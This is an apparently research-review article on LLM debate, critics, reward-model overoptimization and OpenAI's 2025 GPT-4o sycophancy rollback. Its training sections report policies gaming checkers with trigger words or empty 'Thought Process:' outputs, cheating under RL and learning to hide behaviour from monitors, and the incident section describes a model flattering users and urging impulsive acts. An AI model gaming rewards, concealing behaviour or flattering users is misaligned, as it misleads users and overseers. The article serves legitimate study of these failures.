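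Unreadable answers can exaggerate such losses. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited answers to 350 tokens on the multiple-choice questions, 82% of Ministral's final debate answers hit the limit and were unreadable. Debate scored 26.3 points lower than reconsidering alone under that limit, but only 3.3 points lower with a limit of 1,024 tokens. On the arithmetic problems, at most 0.9% of answers were unreadable, too few to explain the 70% figure.

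Debate did help in some other tests, each with 100 questions. Copies of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 90% on the multiple-choice questions after debate and 87% after reconsidering alone. A mixed group of Llamas and Ministrals scored 62% on arithmetic after debate and 50% after reconsidering alone, but did worse with debate on the multiple-choice questions.

Small models also did worse when they debated other models' work. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three judges decided whether a student model's answer was correct, then criticised and refined their verdicts for up to five rounds. The debate lowered accuracy in every configuration the researchers tested. The best judge working alone was right about 90% of the time, so there may have been few wrong verdicts to correct.

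### How many answers change without any critique

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change their answers without any information from peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those contested questions, each copy then reconsidered its first answer separately under three conditions, giving 5,200 cases per condition.

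| What each copy saw | Answers changed | Individual accuracy, contested questions | Group vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet (first answer) | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Its own answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers too | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning too | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

In the full debate, about half the answers changed, but 37% changed even when the copies learned nothing about their peers.

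GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, but that figure covers only questions where its copies disagreed, which are the ones where its answers are least stable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus also saw its peers' answers, it changed only 48%, so seeing them seems to have made it more stable. The wording of the request also matters. On a full set of 198 expert science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

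To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that the copies had kept when reconsidering alone. When the copies saw their peers' answers, they switched to a peer's answer in 960 cases (29.3%). Of those switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the switches may still be due to chance, because each copy reconsidered alone only once and might have changed its answer on a second attempt.

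These counts understate how well the copies used good information, because about half of the wrong answers that remained came from copies with no right peer. The researchers therefore considered only wrong answers where at least one peer was right, and compared them with right answers after adjusting for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. When copies saw only their peers' answers, they corrected 33% of these wrong answers and abandoned about 24% of the right ones. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. So when a right answer was available, the rate of correcting wrong answers was eight or nine points higher than the rate of abandoning right ones.

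This advantage disappeared for copies with no supporters. When a copy was the only one with the right answer and saw its peers' reasoning, it adopted a wrong answer in 96% of 98 cases. A copy whose wrong answer no peer shared corrected it in 76% of cases when at least one peer was right. The group is harmed less than the 96% figure suggests, since a plain vote would usually reject a right answer that only one copy gave.

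The full debate made the group no more accurate than reconsidering alone did, because the 107 group answers it made newly right were offset by 107 it made newly wrong. It also used 57% more tokens. The experiment covered only one round of debate.

### What makes a model adopt a wrong answer

One possible cause is that models defer to the majority. To isolate this effect, Hao and colleagues showed models their peers' answers without reasoning and varied how many peers gave each one. They tested 250 wrong answers that had survived reconsideration. With one right peer and three peers sharing a wrong answer, 14.0% of the answers became right. The figure was 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three. The right answer was available every time, so most of the difference came from how many peers gave it. Following the majority is sensible when peers make independent errors, but copies of the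 same model make many of the same errors. The experiments with a single adviser found that models also tend to give opposing advice too much weight.

The number of peers who agree has much less effect on answers that a model can give reliably. In another test, GPT-4o first answered correctly in 14,055 cases, then saw three peers agree on a wrong answer and one support the right answer. It abandoned its answer in only 5% of these cases. On the contested questions, copies with one supporter adopted a wrong answer in 42% of cases.

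Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5% of their copies adopted the majority's answer, but this measure seems to include copies that already held that answer. For Qwen3-8B, they put the figure at 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of answers changed. Their comparison of agreement within groups is better evidence because it has a control. On the arithmetic problems, an average of 83.5% of Qwen2.5 copies agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after reconsidering alone.

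Another possible cause is that long wrong arguments crowd out a model's own reasoning. To test the effect of the argument, Hao and colleagues kept one peer and one wrong answer fixed and varied the text that accompanied the answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
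| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that does not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim, yet it made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer, so length alone can't explain the results. A plausible argument misled all three models more than the generic text did, but it was also about 100 tokens longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate persuasion from length.

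These rates are not estimates for ordinary debates, because the researchers chose questions on which peers had previously seemed to mislead GPT-4o. They also told each model that it had already answered correctly, which was true of GPT-4o in only about half of the cases.

Added text might also disturb a model's reasoning regardless of its content. *The Cost of Consensus* isolates this effect by showing models unrelated solutions. These lowered Ministral's arithmetic accuracy by 17.0 points compared with reconsidering alone, and debate lowered it by a further 10.6. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when the added text had nothing to do with the question. Ministral's copies also agreed with each other less after debate than after reconsidering alone, so yielding to the majority is an unlikely explanation for its lower accuracy. Qwen2.5, however, did better on arithmetic with unrelated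 solutions than when reconsidering alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that those solutions may have contained useful arithmetic steps.

Telling models to resist their peers has not solved the problem. Hao and colleagues selected the 20% of cases where a copy was most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and told those copies not to change merely because others disagreed. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 points and corrections by 2.1 points, with no detectable change in accuracy.

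### Training models to use disagreement

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, use a mathematical model to explain why debate may add little to a vote. Each model has a degree of belief in every possible answer, and gives more weight to the answers its peers choose. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, its expected belief in the right answer stays the same. That belief rises only if the model's own critique of the solutions favours the right answer more than its existing belief does:

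expected new belief = old belief + critique advantage / total weight of evidence

The total weight grows with every round, so an equally good critique adds less each time. Meanwhile, the models' answers become more alike, which makes the vote less useful. If ρ is the correlation between their answers, the formula for voting errors treats N models as equivalent to

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth only 1.8.

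Liu and colleagues then trained models to be better critics. A model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, read two that gave different answers, and wrote new solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers at both stages. The researchers compared these models with others trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for groups of five copies of a model, before and after one round of debate.

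| Model | Training | Plain vote | After debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | For debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | For debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | For debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate lowered the largest model's average score by 0.6 points before training and raised it by 4.9 points after. But on the test where the models scored highest, debate still lowered the trained Qwen3-4B group's accuracy from 87.0% to 85.9%. On the other three tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

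A plain vote over more answers can still beat debate. With the trained Qwen3-8B, a vote over 32 independent answers scored 43.4% on a hard competition test, compared with 37.9% for the debate. The debate used only ten answers, but five of them required the model to read the whole group's solutions first, so this comparison does not show which method is better for the same amount of computation.

### Advice on one model's reasoning

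In ordinary debate, each model sees its peers' solutions but isn't asked to find particular errors in them. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which each model writes separate advice to every peer about that peer's solution. The adviser can identify a mistake, defend a sound step or ask a question, and the recipient decides what to do with the advice. With four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the group was more accurate than in ordinary debate on all three sets of questions. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 34.8% on competition mathematics, from 52.9% to 56.7% on expert science, and from 76.5% to 78.0% on common misconceptions.

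The advice also made revision more selective. On the mathematics problems, Bao and colleagues divided the chance that a wrong answer became right by the chance that a right answer became wrong. The ratio was 0.85 in ordinary debate and 1.96 with advice. By the break-even formula, a round of ordinary debate improves accuracy when the failure rate is above 54%, and advice lowers that threshold to 34%. A single copy failed 77% of these problems, so even ordinary debate could improve accuracy.

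Extra computation accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers gave other groups the same number of additional model calls but used them differently. Individual answers were on average 2.6 points more accurate with targeted advice than with general notes on the group's solutions, and 3.2 points more accurate than with criticism of each copy's own solution. The groups started from different first answers, so chance may have contributed to these differences.

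The four models write 12 messages of advice to one another before each revision. Over the experiment's four revisions, this brings the total to 68 calls per question, compared with 20 for ordinary debate. The main comparison does not include a plain vote over 68 independent answers, which would show whether the advice is a better use of those calls.

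## Training experiments with reward models, judges and written critiques

Unlike a bad comment, which spoils one answer, a fault learned in training stays in the policy's weights after developers remove the critic. It can also affect every user of the model, as happened with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with faulty checkers. Two of the results it describes show how persistent such faults can be. In one, a policy had learned a trick that fooled its checker. Using a perfect checker on every second training step kept performance from collapsing, but the policy continued to use the trick. In the other, six models learned to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

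Developers can restore earlier weights, but only if they notice the damage. The training score is a poor way to detect it, because it can keep rising while quality falls.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this damage in an experiment that later researchers have built on. Having people judge outputs throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as true quality. They also used this model to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. The smaller models' scores were the proxy reward.

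Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which keeps whichever of n outputs has the highest proxy reward. With both methods, the gold reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the new policy writes, take the natural logarithm of how many times more probable that output has become, then average the results. If every output were 1,000 times as probable as before, the KL divergence would be about 6.9. For selection it depends only on n, and choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives about 5.9. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, where D is the square root of the KL divergence:

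- Best-of-n selection: gold reward = D(α − βD)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = D(α − β log D)

The starting policy's average gold reward is set to zero. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the gain erode sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The second formula is unreliable very close to the starting point.

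The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For selection, α − 2βD = 0, so the peak is at a distance of D = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log D − β = 0, so log D = α/β − 1. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, log D is 1.5 and the reinforcement learning peak is at a distance of about 4.5.

| Distance D | KL divergence | Gold reward, D(1 − 0.4 log D) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
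| 2.0 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8.0 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

By a distance of 8, the policy has lost a quarter of its best gain, and by 12.2 it is no better than when it started.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak out to about 10.3 and raises it to 3.1. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In this experiment, the common safeguard of subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early.

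Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how much it would help to retrain the reward model on fresh judgements along the way. If k successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance D, the gold reward is βD log k higher than with a single reward model. At a distance of 8 in the example, using two reward models would raise it from 1.35 to about 3.6. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which the researchers did not test.

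The gold reward was itself a model's score, so the experiment does not measure any mismatch between that score and what people want. It also compared only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

The pattern also appears in methods that train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward.

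*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a newer law that accounts for the amount of training data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, performance grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Moving the policy further therefore stops helping once K passes a limit set by log M. Doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to a million. The law closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, but it doesn't describe the fall in performance that can follow once gains level off.

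### Rubrics and AI judges

Many developers now score open-ended work, such as medical advice, with a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each request. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubric Dropout* that this kind of reward also leads to overoptimization. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each request and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

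OpenAI's GPT-4o mini supplied the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions to produce the gold score. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

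On medical questions, the gold score fell by only about three points, but on science questions it fell by more than 21 points, from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same request are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A template that satisfies one generic criterion then adds nothing to an answer's score whenever that criterion is left out. The table shows the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter model.

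| Questions | Criteria left out | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The remedy, leaving out half the criteria, slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with the remedy, but developers need a trustworthy gold score to know when to stop. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once. At the smallest model size, the remedy made no difference on medical questions.

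A rubric can also be wrong from the start. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The rubric checked only the name, so the answer earned full marks. Their system has one model look for bad answers that pass a rubric and another repair the rubric before training begins. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

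A short training run may end before any harm appears. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a policy learned only from a fixed critic's scores, and no experiments checked those scores during training. The policy's results on two machine-learning tasks generally improved over 160 steps. The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* was also still improving at step 160.

### Which errors do damage

An error that is the same for every output does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers a judge whose score always equals the true reward plus a constant. This judge ranks outputs as a perfect judge would, so selection makes the same choices. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so the constant cancels out. Yang and colleagues argue, for the same reason, that a fixed bias in either of their judges could not have made the gold score fall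 while the proxy score rose. A gold judge whose errors changed with the policy could have produced that pattern, but the repetitive answers suggest that the decline was real.

Random errors usually slow learning without reversing it. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the signal is weaker but still favours right answers. In general,

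strength of signal = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

One experiment that Gupta and Joshi review reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left a signal of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the rewards reversed, the signal was zero and the model learned nothing. Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

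False alarms cause the harm when an accurate agent revises its work. In training, wrong approvals are worse because they make bad answers more probable, while false alarms mostly waste good examples. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding experiment that compared two checkers with the same signal strength of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8 without errors.

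Wrong approvals do the most damage when the policy can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately planted such errors in a checker. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a checker that approved any answer containing the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that a checker's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training will turn out.

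The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. After the policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were only the phrase "Thought Process:". Training that penalises what a monitor detects can also teach a model to conceal the behaviour instead of giving it up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists concealment of intent among the behaviours that can develop from simpler ways of gaming a score.

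Some wrong approvals don't spread this way. In another of the studies, weak software tests passed some faulty programs and raised the training reward by about eight points. Accuracy on separate tests didn't fall, and the number of wrongly approved programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

### Errors at the top of the range

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why errors in scoring the best outputs matter far more than errors in scoring the worst. The usual training objective combines the reward with a penalty on KL divergence. Its ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

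If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor is e^(10 × score), 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the highest-scoring tenth of the original outputs, and less than 0.01% come from the lowest-scoring tenth.

With even stronger optimization, the policy produces only the outputs that the reward model scores highest. It therefore still ends up with the best output if the reward model ranks the worse half of all outputs in reverse order, but with one of average quality if the reward model reverses the better half. Zhang and colleagues calculate that correctly ranking just the top 10% can be enough for nearly ideal results, even if the reward model ranks the rest incorrectly.

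In one experiment, GPT-4.1 refined rubrics to distinguish between strong answers by comparing pairs of answers and adding criteria that captured the differences. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained on health questions with each rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of a stronger Qwen model.

| Rubric | Share of comparisons won, health |
|---|---:|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% |
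| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of very good, varied answers | 34.4% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so any bias it had could have inflated the gains. However, the trained model's score also rose on HealthBench, a separate test based on experts' criteria, from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last.

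### Accurate reward models that teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still be a poor teacher if its scores are too close together. Suppose one reward model gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The rankings are identical, but the first model's scores barely distinguish the best answer from the worst, so training on them does little to favour the best answer.

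They call this spread the reward variance, measured over the outputs the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, all normalized to a common scale. They built one by squeezing the gold reward's scores together without changing their order.

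| Source of the reward | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own outputs | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Reward model trained only on other outputs | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward with its scores squeezed together | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed version ranked everything correctly but raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the sources of reward, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. Those correlations rest on only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect.

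Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with a proxy and could then fall. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but was too inaccurate to raise the gold reward as much. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed between policies, so a general ranking of reward models can mislead developers about which to use.

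A reward model that works well for choosing among finished attempts may not work well for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that judged whether a coding agent had fixed a bug. When used to choose among finished attempts, they raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used for reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

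Selection only requires the top-scored attempt to be right, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts. The reward model that failed was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with an AUROC 0.095 lower. Its calibration error, the gap between its scores and the actual success rate, was also about three times as large. A poorly calibrated model might give 0.9 to attempts that succeed only 60% of the time. Because the models differed in both respects, this comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse.

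Shum and colleagues then built a better reward model and combined its score with the results of software tests. An agent trained on the combination fixed 54.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on the tests alone. On Terminal-Bench, the agent trained on the combination scored 32.5%, while one trained with a poorly calibrated reward model scored 15.0%.

### When random rewards seemed to work

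In 2025, researchers found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct, raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on a newer mathematics competition.

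One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards brought reliable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the original contrast between Qwen and Llama, and also found that a standard conversation format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. That score therefore probably understated the model's starting ability, and some of the apparent improvement may have come from adapting to the format.

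A second explanation involves clipping, the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output. Clipping may keep random updates from cancelling out, so that they strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, finding the effect of clipping too small to act as a learning signal. It argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Less variety can make a model more confident and bring out abilities it already had. The paper also reports gains outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

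*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the results still differed, so chance in the rewards and the choice of answers can't fully explain the effect. Training also brought little improvement when the prompts were only random tokens. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model's existing abilities and on whether the prompt calls for them.

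The cause remains disputed, but these results expose a weakness in many training experiments, because an improvement does not show that the reward taught the model anything. Random rewards are a useful control, like a plain second attempt in revision experiments. Gupta and Joshi recommend including them, using more than one model family, and testing on material written after the model's training data was collected. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

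### Training on written critiques

Unlike a score, a written critique can identify what was wrong with an answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to use critiques in training. Early methods used the critique to get a better answer, then trained the model on that answer alone. Later methods kept the critique in the training text, so the model learned how to use criticism to correct an answer. The second approach may leave the model dependent on a critic that won't always be available.

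*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found that training a model on pairs of attempts, with a critique in between, improved its second attempts but barely improved its first. The model had become better at using criticism but not much better at doing the task without it.

The paper tests two ways of making the benefit last. In the first, the model learns to produce its improved second answer on its first attempt, without seeing the critique. In the second, it also learns to predict what the critic will write. Both methods did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. The second also lets the model write its own critiques when no critic is available.

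*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a method that gives more detailed guidance. As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, the model first answers without help. A copy of the model then reads the answer and the critique, and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer. If the critique points out a wrong step, the copy gives that step a lower probability. The original model learns to match these probabilities without seeing the critique. *MulFeRL* then tests the trained model on single attempts without feedback, which is the right test of whether the benefit lasts.

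Critiques can also help the policy produce good answers that it would rarely find by itself. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), the model answers a question, revises its answers after critiques, and learns from both the scores and the revisions. The content of the critique mattered a lot in a test on a Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. When told only that its answer was wrong, the model revised it successfully in about 2% of cases, and adding the correct answer did not raise that rate. With a step-by-step critique, it succeeded in 36% of cases.

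In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic by rewarding it according to how well a fixed coding model corrected its own programs after reading the critique. The critic also helped a stronger coding model than the one it had trained with. The largest relative improvement over several rounds was 106.1%, equivalent to a rise such as 10% to 20.6%.

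*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) applies the same idea to critics that advise an agent during a task. The critic learns only from whether the agent succeeds. After training, it also helped new agents with new kinds of task. In both studies, the weights of the model receiving the advice stay the same, so any harm or benefit ends when the critic is removed.

A critic's reward can include a penalty for the harm it does. In *ProCrit* (2026), a sarcasm-detection system, the critic gains a point when its feedback turns a wrong answer right, loses a point when the model changes its answer and ends up wrong, and otherwise earns nothing. If only two answers are possible, the average reward is p·r − (1 − p)·h, which is the net change in accuracy from the break-even calculation. False alarms about correct answers therefore lower the critic's reward when they lead the model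 to switch to a wrong one.

Another approach is to train the policy to judge criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) randomly gives the policy supportive, neutral or opposing feedback and assigns a separate reward to each of the four outcomes of a revision. A reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the answer was right all along or the policy corrected it. Separate rewards could address the chemistry model's tendency to give up right answers.

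As an agent improves, it stops making the mistakes that its critic learned to find, so *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains the critic alongside the agent. The paper compares revisions based on critiques with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computation. The revisions brought larger gains than the fresh attempts throughout training on both sets of tasks, and their advantage was greatest late in training.

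*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* also updates the critic and the policy in turn. The critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the policy follows its advice, and that aspect of the answer improves. The policy then trains on the successful revisions so that it can keep the improvement without the critic. Open-ended writing, however, has no answer key to confirm that a revision is better.

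## Reports from deployed systems

Faults that researchers produce in training experiments also appear in products. Company reports can show that a bad reward did harm at scale and what the harm looked like. They rarely show what the system would have done without that reward, because a company usually changes several things at once and releases the result to all users. Companies also choose what to disclose, and most of the figures here come from the company that built the system.

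### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday the company could see a problem. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

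OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. These measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Training on such ratings would normally require a reward model that predicts them, although OpenAI did not describe this step.

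The company believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how adding another signal can do this without changing the primary one.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from predicted user ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings have 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.66 |
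| Total if ratings have 50% of the weight | 0.65 | 0.75 |

In this example, training favours flattery as soon as user ratings have more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI called the diagnosis an "early assessment". It thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

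The rollback is the closest thing to an experiment here. It is evidence that the update was to blame, but it removed every change at once, so it doesn't show whether the ratings were responsible. Testing that would take a second training run without the new signal, and OpenAI did not report one.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation on April 29: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". It described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second statement, three days later, described the reward based on them as an addition, so it is unclear how new the practice was. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought the company had not used such a reward before. In comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Lowe called any use of thumbs-up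 data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Why the tests missed it

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, but none of the sets used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

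That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval should do well on these measures even if its answers haven't improved. Both the tests and the new reward could favor approval over better answers, just as a critic and a policy can share errors.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert human testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good metrics and gave the metrics more weight, which it later called "the wrong call".

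OpenAI then announced several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even when the measurements looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some users could volunteer to try models early.
- Release notes would describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

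It had also promised in the first statement to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Both statements appeared within a week of the rollback, too soon to show whether any of this worked.

### How a reward for playfulness spread goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a more trivial fault in much more detail. The company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

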